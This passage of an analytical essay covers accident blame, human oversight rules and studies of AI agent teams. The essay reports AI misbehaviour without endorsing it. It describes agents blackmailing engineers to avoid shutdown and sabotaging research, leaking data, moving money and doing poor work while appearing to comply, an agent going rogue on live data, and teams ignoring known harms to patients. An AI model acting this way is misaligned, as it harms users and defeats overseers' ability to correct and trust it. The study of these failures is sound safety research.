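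The 737 MAX fits Elish's argument well. Some commentators blamed the pilots' skills, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Other pilots might not have done much better. Boeing's own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and the only crew that landed safely after the malfunction had an extra pilot to help. Official investigators, however, looked beyond the pilots. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*) and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

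Tempe is a harder case because the operator could probably have prevented the crash by doing what Uber had trained her to do. She hadn't chosen to disable the emergency braking or to work without a colleague, but she had chosen to watch her phone. Although the NTSB does not assign blame, its statement of the probable cause begins with her failure to monitor the road and lists Uber's failings as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

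Blaming the system can excuse this kind of negligence. The operator's phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which would explain a wandering gaze or a slow reaction more easily than a decision to start streaming. Dozens of uneventful trips may have made streaming feel safe, but she still chose to do it, and she knew that Uber prohibited it.

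Managers can also avoid blame by pointing to the system. If the cause is an "inadequate safety culture", nobody in particular has to answer for removing the second operator. It's fairer to ask what each person decided and what they knew at the time, and several people can be seriously at fault for the same death. However, the worst conduct isn't always the most useful thing to change. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, but this didn't stop another from doing the same. Automatic braking would have protected the woman who died, regardless of who was in the operator's seat.

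Elish's argument explains the Replit case less well. The Stack faulted the user, but Masad accepted responsibility on the company's behalf, and Lemkin wrote that Replit "went rogue". That phrase can also shield people from blame, because it draws attention to the agent's behaviour and away from whoever gave it access to live data. In the AISI case, the maintainer did not accept the code, so there was no failure to blame them for. If they had accepted it, they would have been an obvious person to blame, even though they had no say in AISI's decision to give the agents internet access.

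### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often human oversight works, because investigators are much more likely to study its failures. The NTSB would have investigated the same crash whether Uber's operators had caught 99 of the software's 100 potentially fatal errors or missed the only one it made. The argument for keeping operators would be far stronger in the first case.

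Near misses are easy to overlook. Humans intervened successfully on the flight before the Lion Air crash, but the log omitted the most important details, and the flight might have attracted little attention if the next one had landed safely. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Some agents might have behaved just as badly in those tests but failed for other reasons.

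Organisations could collect some of the missing evidence. Uber used a tablet to ask operators after each takeover whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Counting the takeovers marked as hazardous would give a rough estimate of how often operators prevented harm. The estimate would be too high if operators sometimes took over when the car would have coped, so engineers would need to replay the takeovers in simulation to see what the software would have done.

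Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events in Tempe was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Yet Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash. An investigator who starts from a death can nearly always find a barrier that would have prevented it, without having to count the days when the same barrier was missing and no accident happened.

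Evidence from before an accident is more convincing, such as the 18 operators whom Uber caught using their phones and the test pilot's ten-second response. But the House committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and any project that large probably produces warnings that come to nothing. A fair judgement of Boeing would consider how often its test pilots reported such results and what happened to the other aircraft. Still, a test pilot had called the result "catastrophic", which was reason enough for Boeing to repeat the simulator test with more pilots and the full set of alerts, even without knowing that two aircraft would crash. Repeating it would have cost little compared with the rest of the programme.

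## Experiments on teams of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can come close to rerunning a project with the same workers in different roles, which nobody can do with a human project like the 737 MAX. They give the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents, all running on the same model, and repeat both many times. The agents have the same training and abilities in both cases, so a consistent difference in safety has to come from the organisation: how the team splits the work, what each agent can see and which agents can overrule others.

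### More effective but less ethical

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 12 tasks. In ten, a fictional consultancy advised a client who could make more money by harming people, in ways modelled on real cases that US agencies had punished. The other two involved writing software. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to follow its published principles. AI graders scored each proposal on business value and on how well it followed those principles.

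Teams did better than single agents on business value and worse on ethics. In one scenario, a bank wanted to earn more. It earned the most from poorer customers, who often extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed helping them improve their finances. A team proposed finding them by zip code, offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics in this scenario, while teams averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

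Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals received the highest ethics scores, but this explains only a small part of the gap between them. Leaving out refusals reduced the gap from 2.9 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Only one person rated each proposal, but a few unusual raters are unlikely to account for a difference that large.

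The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, completed them without considering who might be hurt. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The proposal therefore came mostly from the agents who hadn't objected.

In one of the software tasks, agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation. On one team, an agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote ranking code that put the most suspect articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The ranking looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to chase views, since putting suspect articles first would be correct in a tool for fact-checkers.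 Each part may have made sense to whoever built it, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, some flat and some hierarchical, and found that team structure had only small effects on ethics. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. Group size may matter more in other settings. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction could magnify or even reverse the biases of individual models, and that these effects did not grow steadily with the number of agents.

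The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and in the second software task, which concerned hospital patients, but it stayed the same in news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. So dividing work among agents doesn't always make them behave worse, and a model that already behaves badly alone has less room to get worse in a team.

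### One manager and eight coders

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause by having agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, *Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case would be fatal, according to the task description. The client wanted the program to catch at least 95% of septic patients and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

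No program could both catch 95% of the septic patients and stay within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those 28 meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to about $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14, so even a perfect program would have missed half of the septic patients. The agents therefore had to compromise. The researchers measured safety as the share of septic patients the program caught.

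In the basic team, a manager split the project into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. Compared with a single agent, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The drop was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A drop of 59 points means 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 septic patients in the test.

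The researchers tried many changes to the team. The table shows how many percentage points several arrangements added to the share of septic patients caught, compared with the basic team.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Team with a group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 | +6.3 | +0.3 |
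| Team with a safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 | +10.5 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 | −0.6 | +15.9 |
| Team with both document and lead | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 | +10.9 | +19.1 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole system had to achieve. Combining the safety lead with the safety document worked most reliably.

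With Mythos Preview, the basic team must have caught fewer than 16% of septic patients on average, since the best arrangement scored 84 points higher and no score can exceed 100%. A team that put cost first could have caught up to half of them within the budget. Many of the basic team's programs were therefore probably broken, for instance because they discharged almost everyone, and nobody had noticed. The single agent wasn't safe either, since by the same reasoning it caught at most about 75%.

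A program with a higher safety score isn't always better. The easiest way to catch every septic patient is to treat everyone, which costs four times the budget. Some of the improvement from the document probably came from agents becoming more cautious, and a hospital with few beds might want less caution than the best-scoring teams showed.

### Why reviewers didn't help

Peer review did not reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent, whether each coder had a reviewer, coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. This was true even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer may approve one module before the others exist, and the worst failures appeared only when someone ran the finished program on patient records.

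Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't work either. These coders were also told to fix any safety problem they saw, from any module, so they had much the same responsibility as the safety lead, except mainly that eight agents shared it. Safety was also a separate assignment for the lead, while the coders each had a module to finish as well. People who had to watch gauges while doing two other tasks missed failures for a similar reason.

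Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A larger group can still be about as likely to help the victim, because if each of five listeners independently had a 31% chance of helping, at least one would help 84% of the time. By contrast, nine AI agents together were less likely to deal with a problem than one agent alone.

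To test this explanation, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts of 1,054 runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. The researchers first estimated the single agent's average advantage over the basic team across all five models, then re-estimated it among runs that were alike in these three respects.

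| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours therefore account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the gap. This calculation is called a mediation analysis because it estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. Almost two-thirds of the reduction came at the last step, so failing to act on problems mattered more than failing to notice them. Some agents saw that the program was failing to detect septic patients but said that someone else should fix it, or argued that it didn't need fixing. The same behaviours explained 76% of the improvement from a safety lead but only 6% of the improvement from the document, which fits the idea that the document worked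 by making agents more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the 84% is not a causal estimate. They randomly assigned the arrangement, but not whether an agent tried to fix a problem, and the runs with fixes may have gone better for other reasons. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's final score, which could have influenced the behaviours it recorded, even though it had to quote evidence for each one. The stronger evidence for diffusion of responsibility is that having one lead usually helped, while having eight equally responsible coders did not.

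The safety lead received responsibility and authority together, so it is unclear from its success which mattered more. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) uses a design that could help separate their effects. The workers' instructions stay the same, and the only change is whether the manager can order them to redo their work or only comment on it.

### Weaker results on other tasks

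The explanation fits the news recommender much less well. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models, but by only 3 points with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the other task, so a company can't test its model on one team project and assume that the gap will be similar on the next.

Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for only 16% of the recommender gap, a share that was not statistically significant. In the basic teams, agents discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. Adding a safety lead alone raised the average score by 1.5 points. Adding both the lead and the document brought most models to within a few points of a single agent's score, but Opus 4.6 remained about 8 points behind.

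One possible reason is that the teams chose a different kind of program from the start. In the earlier study, single agents often added fixed rules against suspicious articles, such as those with headlines in capitals, while teams mostly relied on a language model's predictions. A safety lead who tests the finished program might not see the missing rules as a fault. The goal was also impossible to meet, because the target was 5% misinformation and a full list of 50 articles had to include at least five with misinformation, or 10%.

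Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consultancy tasks with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, adding the lead was enough to raise the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. An agent with this authority is harder to drop from an email list than the objectors in the first study. Most other models started with a smaller gap between teams and single agents, so a lead had less to correct.

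### When checking between agents works

Checking by other agents can work when the checker sees the whole result. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as a "mother" and a school "principal". Other copies of the model, in the same roles, then judged the answer and could send it back for revision. On prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers 81.4% of the time without the roles, 59% with the role instruction alone and 3.6% when the other copies also reviewed its answers.

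This study is mainly about personas, because the agents didn't divide a job into different tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, the role instruction alone did slightly worse than a list of safety principles, which left 53.2% of answers unsafe. But in a separate test, the role instruction alone reduced an AI agent's rate of blackmail from 65% to 8%. The critics also had an easier job than the reviewers of the sepsis program, because a harmful answer is visible on the page, while someone has to run the program to discover that it sends septic patients home.

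A team's structure also affects how errors spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared agents working separately with teams that had a coordinator or whose members debated each other's answers. Agents working separately could not correct each other, whereas a coordinator could check their reasoning before combining it. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that errors were 17.2 times as common with separate agents as with a single agent, and 4.4 times as common with a coordinator.

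A simple example shows how a coordinator could help. Suppose a project has eight parts, each with a 2% chance of a serious error, and any one error ruins the result. Without checks, the project fails about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). A coordinator who catches three-quarters of the errors reduces that to about 4%. This model can't produce the figure of 17.2, because eight parts can raise the failure rate at most eightfold. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* warns that the reported figures are averages over different tasks and teams, so a designer shouldn't use them to predict a particular team's failure rate.

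The sepsis team failed even though it also had a coordinator. The coordinator could read the files and run the program, but it had no specific duty to do so before handing over the result. A coordinator is useful only if it checks the work, and a chart of who reports to whom doesn't show whether it does.

### Bad bosses, bad colleagues and bad memories

The agents in the teams described so far cooperated and had no reason to mislead each other. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent behaves when the people and agents around it push it towards unsafe actions. They gave a worker agent 210 tasks in a simulated office, such as screening job applicants or preparing a security report. The messages from its supervisor, the messages from its fellow agents and its stored memories could each be protective, neutral or harmful. The researchers tested 16 combinations of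 these on six models from different companies, with one run per task.

In the neutral setting, the worker did something unsafe in 26.7% of runs. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of unsafe behaviour when one influence changed from protective to harmful and the other two stayed neutral.

| Influence | Leaked protected information | Took a harmful action, such as moving money | Did poor work while appearing to comply |
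|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4% → 51% | 4% → 50% | 26% → 61% |
| Fellow agents | 2% → 24% | 5% → 52% | 27% → 61% |
| Memory | 4% → 40% | 3% → 40% | 23% → 56% |

All three kinds of behaviour were most common with two harmful influences and less common with three. Leaks, for example, occurred in 16.5% of runs with no harmful influence, about 39% with one, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. For each kind, five of the six models showed the drop from two influences to three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third source of pressure adds little once the first two dominate, and may bring in conflicting messages. Another possibility is that some models treated it as a warning sign when everyone around them urged the same thing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

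The models differed widely. A harmful supervisor raised the overall rate of unsafe behaviour from 30% to 75% for GPT-5.2, but only from 13% to 21% for Tencent's HY-3. Harmful colleagues raised the rate of harmful actions from 18% to 80% for GPT-5.2, but only from 26% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Sonnet 4.6 was one of the worst models when two or three influences were harmful, so a model that changes little under one harmful influence may still behave unsafely under a combination.

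These results are better evidence about the effects of pressure than about the division of work. In the harmful settings, the supervisor or the other agents often told the worker directly to skip an approval or send out restricted material. The protective messages contained the opposite instructions. In one example, fellow agents kept recommending a "disclosure workflow", and the worker ran it five times, sending out confidential information and transferring money each time. An agent that does this is too obedient, and narrowing its job wouldn't necessarily change that.

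Workerville tests one remedy a designer might try, surrounding an agent with sensible colleagues. It helped only a little. When the supervisor was harmful, protective fellow agents reduced leaks from 50% to 44% and harmful actions from 49% to 40%, but did not reduce poor work. When the agent had harmful memories, adding a protective supervisor and protective colleagues raised leaks from 42% to 52%. Luo and colleagues have no explanation for this increase, and about 30% of the possible comparisons were missing, so the result needs repeating. Only the worker could use tools in these experiments, so a limit on what it could send or transfer, like Replit's separation of databases, would have stayed in force whatever its colleagues said.

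### Teams with no people in them

The sepsis and recommender experiments forced agents to choose between goals that no program could meet at once. A human contractor would probably have asked the client which goal mattered more, but these agents had no client to ask. The gap between teams and single agents might be smaller on ordinary projects, where doing the job well and doing it safely usually go together. But it could stay large if much of it arises because nobody tests the finished product, which can happen on any project.

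The use of AI judges is a smaller concern here than the reliance on one company's models. The sepsis and news scores came from running the programs, not from AI judges. People confirmed the ethics gap in the consultancy, and Workerville's judges agreed with human reviewers in 95% to 98% of the cases used to check them. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the earlier study found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment in which a team drifted into making false reports while a single agent in the same scenario did not, but one blogger's test can't show how common this is.

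None of these teams had a human member. A hospital would probably test the sepsis program on old patient records before using it, and a single test would show that it missed most of the septic patients. These experiments therefore measure the team's errors, *e* in the earlier formula, and not harm to patients. But a person who receives finished work from a manager, eight coders and several reviewers may assume that one of them has already tested it.

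To measure whether agents' reviews make people check less carefully, researchers could hide a serious fault in a finished program and ask people to approve it for use. Some would be told that one agent had written it, and others that a team of agents had written and reviewed it. If the second group ran fewer tests, the agents' reviews would be making the human check worse as well as failing to replace it. The experiment could also name some participants as responsible for safety, to test whether the arrangement that worked best for agents also works for the people supervising them.

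## Surveys of workers, maps of risk and reviews of oversight rules

Organisational psychologists study safety mostly by surveying workers about their jobs. These surveys can show whether people in certain kinds of job work less safely, which is useful to know before an AI system changes what a job involves.

### Demands, resources and safe work

In *Safety at Work*, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) pooled 203 samples totaling 186,440 people. They divided job features into demands, such as hazards and complexity, and resources, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment. People whose jobs had more hazards and complexity tended to be more burned out, while people with more resources tended to be more engaged in their work. Burnout was associated with less safe work, and engagement with safer work. In every industry, a supportive environment explained more of the differences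 between people than any other resource did, but the most important demand varied by industry.

An AI system that takes over the routine cases could increase a worker's demands and reduce their resources at the same time, by leaving them only the complicated cases and less say over how to handle them. But harder work isn't always less safe. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), another meta-analysis, looked separately at challenge stressors, which are demands that people can find rewarding to meet. These had almost no relationship with injuries or with following safety rules, though they were associated with slightly more near misses.

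The large sample makes the correlations more precise, but it can't show what causes them. A well-run company may both support its staff and maintain its machines, so support would correlate with safety even if it prevented no accidents. Injuries could also be the cause, since someone recovering from one may feel burned out and describe the job as hazardous. And when the same person rates both the job and their own behaviour, a bad mood can lower both ratings and create a correlation by itself.

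Self-reports are especially weak evidence about oversight, because people can't report an error they never noticed. They can also overestimate how careful they are, as many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to have done.

### How a new machine changes the job

In *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, Parker and Grote (2020) argue that technology affects safety largely by changing people's autonomy, use of skills, feedback, contact with colleagues and workload. Technology can improve or worsen each of these. Automation can remove dull and dangerous tasks and leave more time for skilled ones, or turn skilled work into monitoring. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners in the 1980s, technologists gained influence in one, while radiologists kept their central role in the other.

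Parker and Grote's best evidence for autonomy is a 1990 factory study by Toby Wall and colleagues. It compared an arrangement in which machine operators could fix problems themselves with one in which they monitored the machines and left problems to specialists. The system performed better when operators could fix problems, especially where problems were frequent and varied, and the operators' well-being was also higher.

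But they also cite a 2019 experiment by Itoh and Inagaki in which a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two designs that gave them the final say. The two results are compatible if autonomy helps only people who understand the problem. A machine operator can often see why a part has jammed, but someone supervising a language model usually can't see why it gave a wrong answer. The supervisor may therefore gain less from the authority to correct it.

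People need feedback to learn and to keep their skills. A radiologist can learn from hearing about cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. An official who approves an AI system's recommendations but never hears what happened to the applicants may go on making the same mistake for years.

Parker and Grote draw on the principle that organisations should hold people accountable only for processes they can understand, predict and influence. Some researchers they cite would prefer to automate very complex systems fully and hold the designers and operating companies accountable. That would be fairer to operators, but it would make the public safer only if the system performs better without a human operator.

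### Imagined failures in 2,078 tasks

Surveys can't cover jobs that don't exist yet. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate the risks with a language model. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent was assisting or replacing the worker.

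None of these scenarios is an observed event. The table shows roughly how many fell into each category, calculated from the percentages that La Malfa and colleagues report.

| Imagined risk | Agent assists the worker | Agent replaces the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the situation, gives bad advice or acts wrongly | 1,780 (37%) | 780 (22%) |
| Workers lose skills or stop checking | 1,730 (36%) | 50 (2%) |
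| Operations fail | 120 (3%) | 620 (17%) |
| Organisation loses money | 40 (1%) | 440 (12%) |
| Organisation's reputation suffers | 150 (3%) | 370 (10%) |
| Other | 980 (20%) | 1,290 (36%) |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that agents that assist workers mainly put those workers at risk, by eroding their skills, while agents that replace workers mainly put the organisation at risk, through operational failures and financial losses. The table shows this contrast clearly, but agent errors are the largest category in both columns. About 80% of the scenarios classed as skill loss described people who stop questioning or checking the agent, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling.

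The contrast may partly reflect how the model interpreted replacement. Bainbridge's theory predicts more deskilling when a machine does the whole task, because the person gets no practice. But only 3% of the skill-loss scenarios involved replacement. The researchers defined replacement as the agent doing the task without the worker, so the model may have treated these cases as leaving nobody to lose a skill. In a real company, someone may still have to do the task when the agent fails.

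The severity labels need similarly careful reading. The model rated 88% of agent errors as high or critical and 79% of skill losses as limited. But the two problems can occur together, and a severe error is more likely to cause harm if the people who should catch it have stopped checking.

Forty-five workers from ten occupations found the scenarios plausible, giving them an average score of 4.03 out of 5. Everyone in an occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the workers' ratings covered only about 100 of the 8,356. An AI judge rated the whole set and gave an average of 4.81. Neither score measures how often such events happen, since a rare accident can still be plausible. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as real-world rates.

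When the researchers added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from a study of AI agents, some of them required a new category for geopolitical and security risks, which none of the imagined scenarios fit. A company could still use the list as prompts when planning a new role, provided it also looks at actual incidents.

### What European law requires

Governments increasingly decide part of the division of work by requiring a person to oversee AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are classed as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates.

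The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* places its duties on the company that supplies the system. The supplier must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
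- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Neither article explicitly mentions time, though "support" could include it.

Under Article 14, a system can comply whether it waits for approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or acts unless somebody presses a stop button (level 6). The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

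The duty on automation bias may be less effective than it seems, since training on over-reliance reduced only one of the two kinds of mistake in Skitka's experiment.

As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but legislators postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. Companies preparing for the rules therefore have no official standard for effective oversight.

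### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Many other governments have adopted similar rules. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does, while others emphasised the need for human discretion, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does. An agency can formally comply with a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve" on each one, even if that person approves everything.

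Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, which fits much of the experimental evidence on people who check AI advice. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe enough to use and by letting vendors and agencies "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms", leaving the overseer to take the blame as a moral crumple zone.

The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. A review of policies shows what governments require, but not whether agencies adopted worse tools as a result. That would take evidence that agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't promise human oversight. The argument is still plausible, and requiring human oversight remains popular. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current US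 policy on government AI, including the White House's National Policy Framework.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify why it is appropriate and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to rely on the overseer, much as EASA did with airlines that wanted to remove a pilot from the controls. But a public review can also become a formality, and the reviewers may know less about the system than the overseers do.

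Green also describes a case in which oversight seems to have worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and child-welfare staff overrode many of its errors. It probably helped that they had the reports as well as the scores, since an implausible score is easier to spot next to the facts of the case.

### Giving overseers what they need

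Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful than Green. They define an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** they can pay attention and act on their decisions.
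- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

In their account, anyone who meets the first three is also morally responsible for the outcome. Conversely, if nothing on the screen could have revealed an error, it's unfair to blame the overseer for missing it, and it was a mistake to rely on them to catch it.

To meet these conditions, overseers need enough time, training that includes real system errors, and work that holds their attention. Their other duties shouldn't conflict with oversight, as they would for a personnel manager who has to hire the highest-scoring candidates and also make sure that the scores are fair. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can also backfire. Overseers who have to file a report whenever they override the system may let an error through because they can't easily explain their doubts. An organisation could avoid this by asking overseers to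 explain their decisions in a random sample of all cases, including approvals.

Later work has added to the list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies work design theory to the overseer's job and argues that people who identify with the role are more likely to see their contribution as meaningful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that a capable overseer also needs a feasible way to intervene, which depends on the effort required and the consequences of delay. Someone with full authority to halt a factory might hesitate if each false alarm meant losing a day's production.

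The evidence that these changes work is uneven. Authority helped the operators in Wall's factory, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command they had full authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed overall, but cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors.

Overseers' workload is part of the case for giving them more time. Green has pointed out that they often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). Suppose an official has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, the official can check only 96 of them, or 24%. Even if they find every error in those cases, they will catch only about a quarter of all errors, unless something helps them choose the right cases to check. More training wouldn't raise that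 limit unless it made the checks faster.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method that automatically assigns each decision to a machine or a person. The machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. But at 95%, the right answer is missing from the set in up to 5% of cases, so the person either can't choose it or never sees the case. The method therefore suits tasks where occasional errors are tolerable or someone can correct them later.

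A weakness of the four conditions is that they depend on words such as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues left the definition vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, but an organisation therefore can't tell from the definition alone whether its overseers have enough of either. Article 14 has the same weakness, since it requires effective oversight without setting a minimum catch rate.

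An agency could collect the kind of evidence Green asks for before adopting a tool. It could hide 100 known errors among old cases and have its staff review the cases at their normal pace. This would measure the staff's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The agency could then repeat the test with half the workload. If staff caught 30 errors the first time and 70 the second, the agency would know that it needed to hire more overseers or give each one fewer cases before it could rely on their approval.

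## How this compares with work on the model itself

Most of the changes in the earlier sections leave the AI model as it is and alter who checks it, what it can access or who is responsible for the result. Developers can also change the model so that it makes fewer harmful errors, or look inside it for signs of problems that don't show in its behaviour.

### What alignment training changes

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it on example conversations and reward the kinds of answers they want. Alignment training is the part of this process meant to produce honest, harmless behaviour. Developers can't cover every situation in which a model will be used, so the training is useful only if good behaviour carries over to situations it didn't include.

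*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Almost all the models' safety training had consisted of chats in which they had no tools. The researchers think that when the models had to act on their own, they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

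They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three scenarios. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Million tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, showing correct behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | 29 | 3% |
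| More of the same, with reasons | 85 | 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour made surprisingly little difference until the examples also explained the reasons for it. The advice conversations resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text in which the model faced the dilemma itself.

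The advice training also carried over better to a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures, so it can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

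In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

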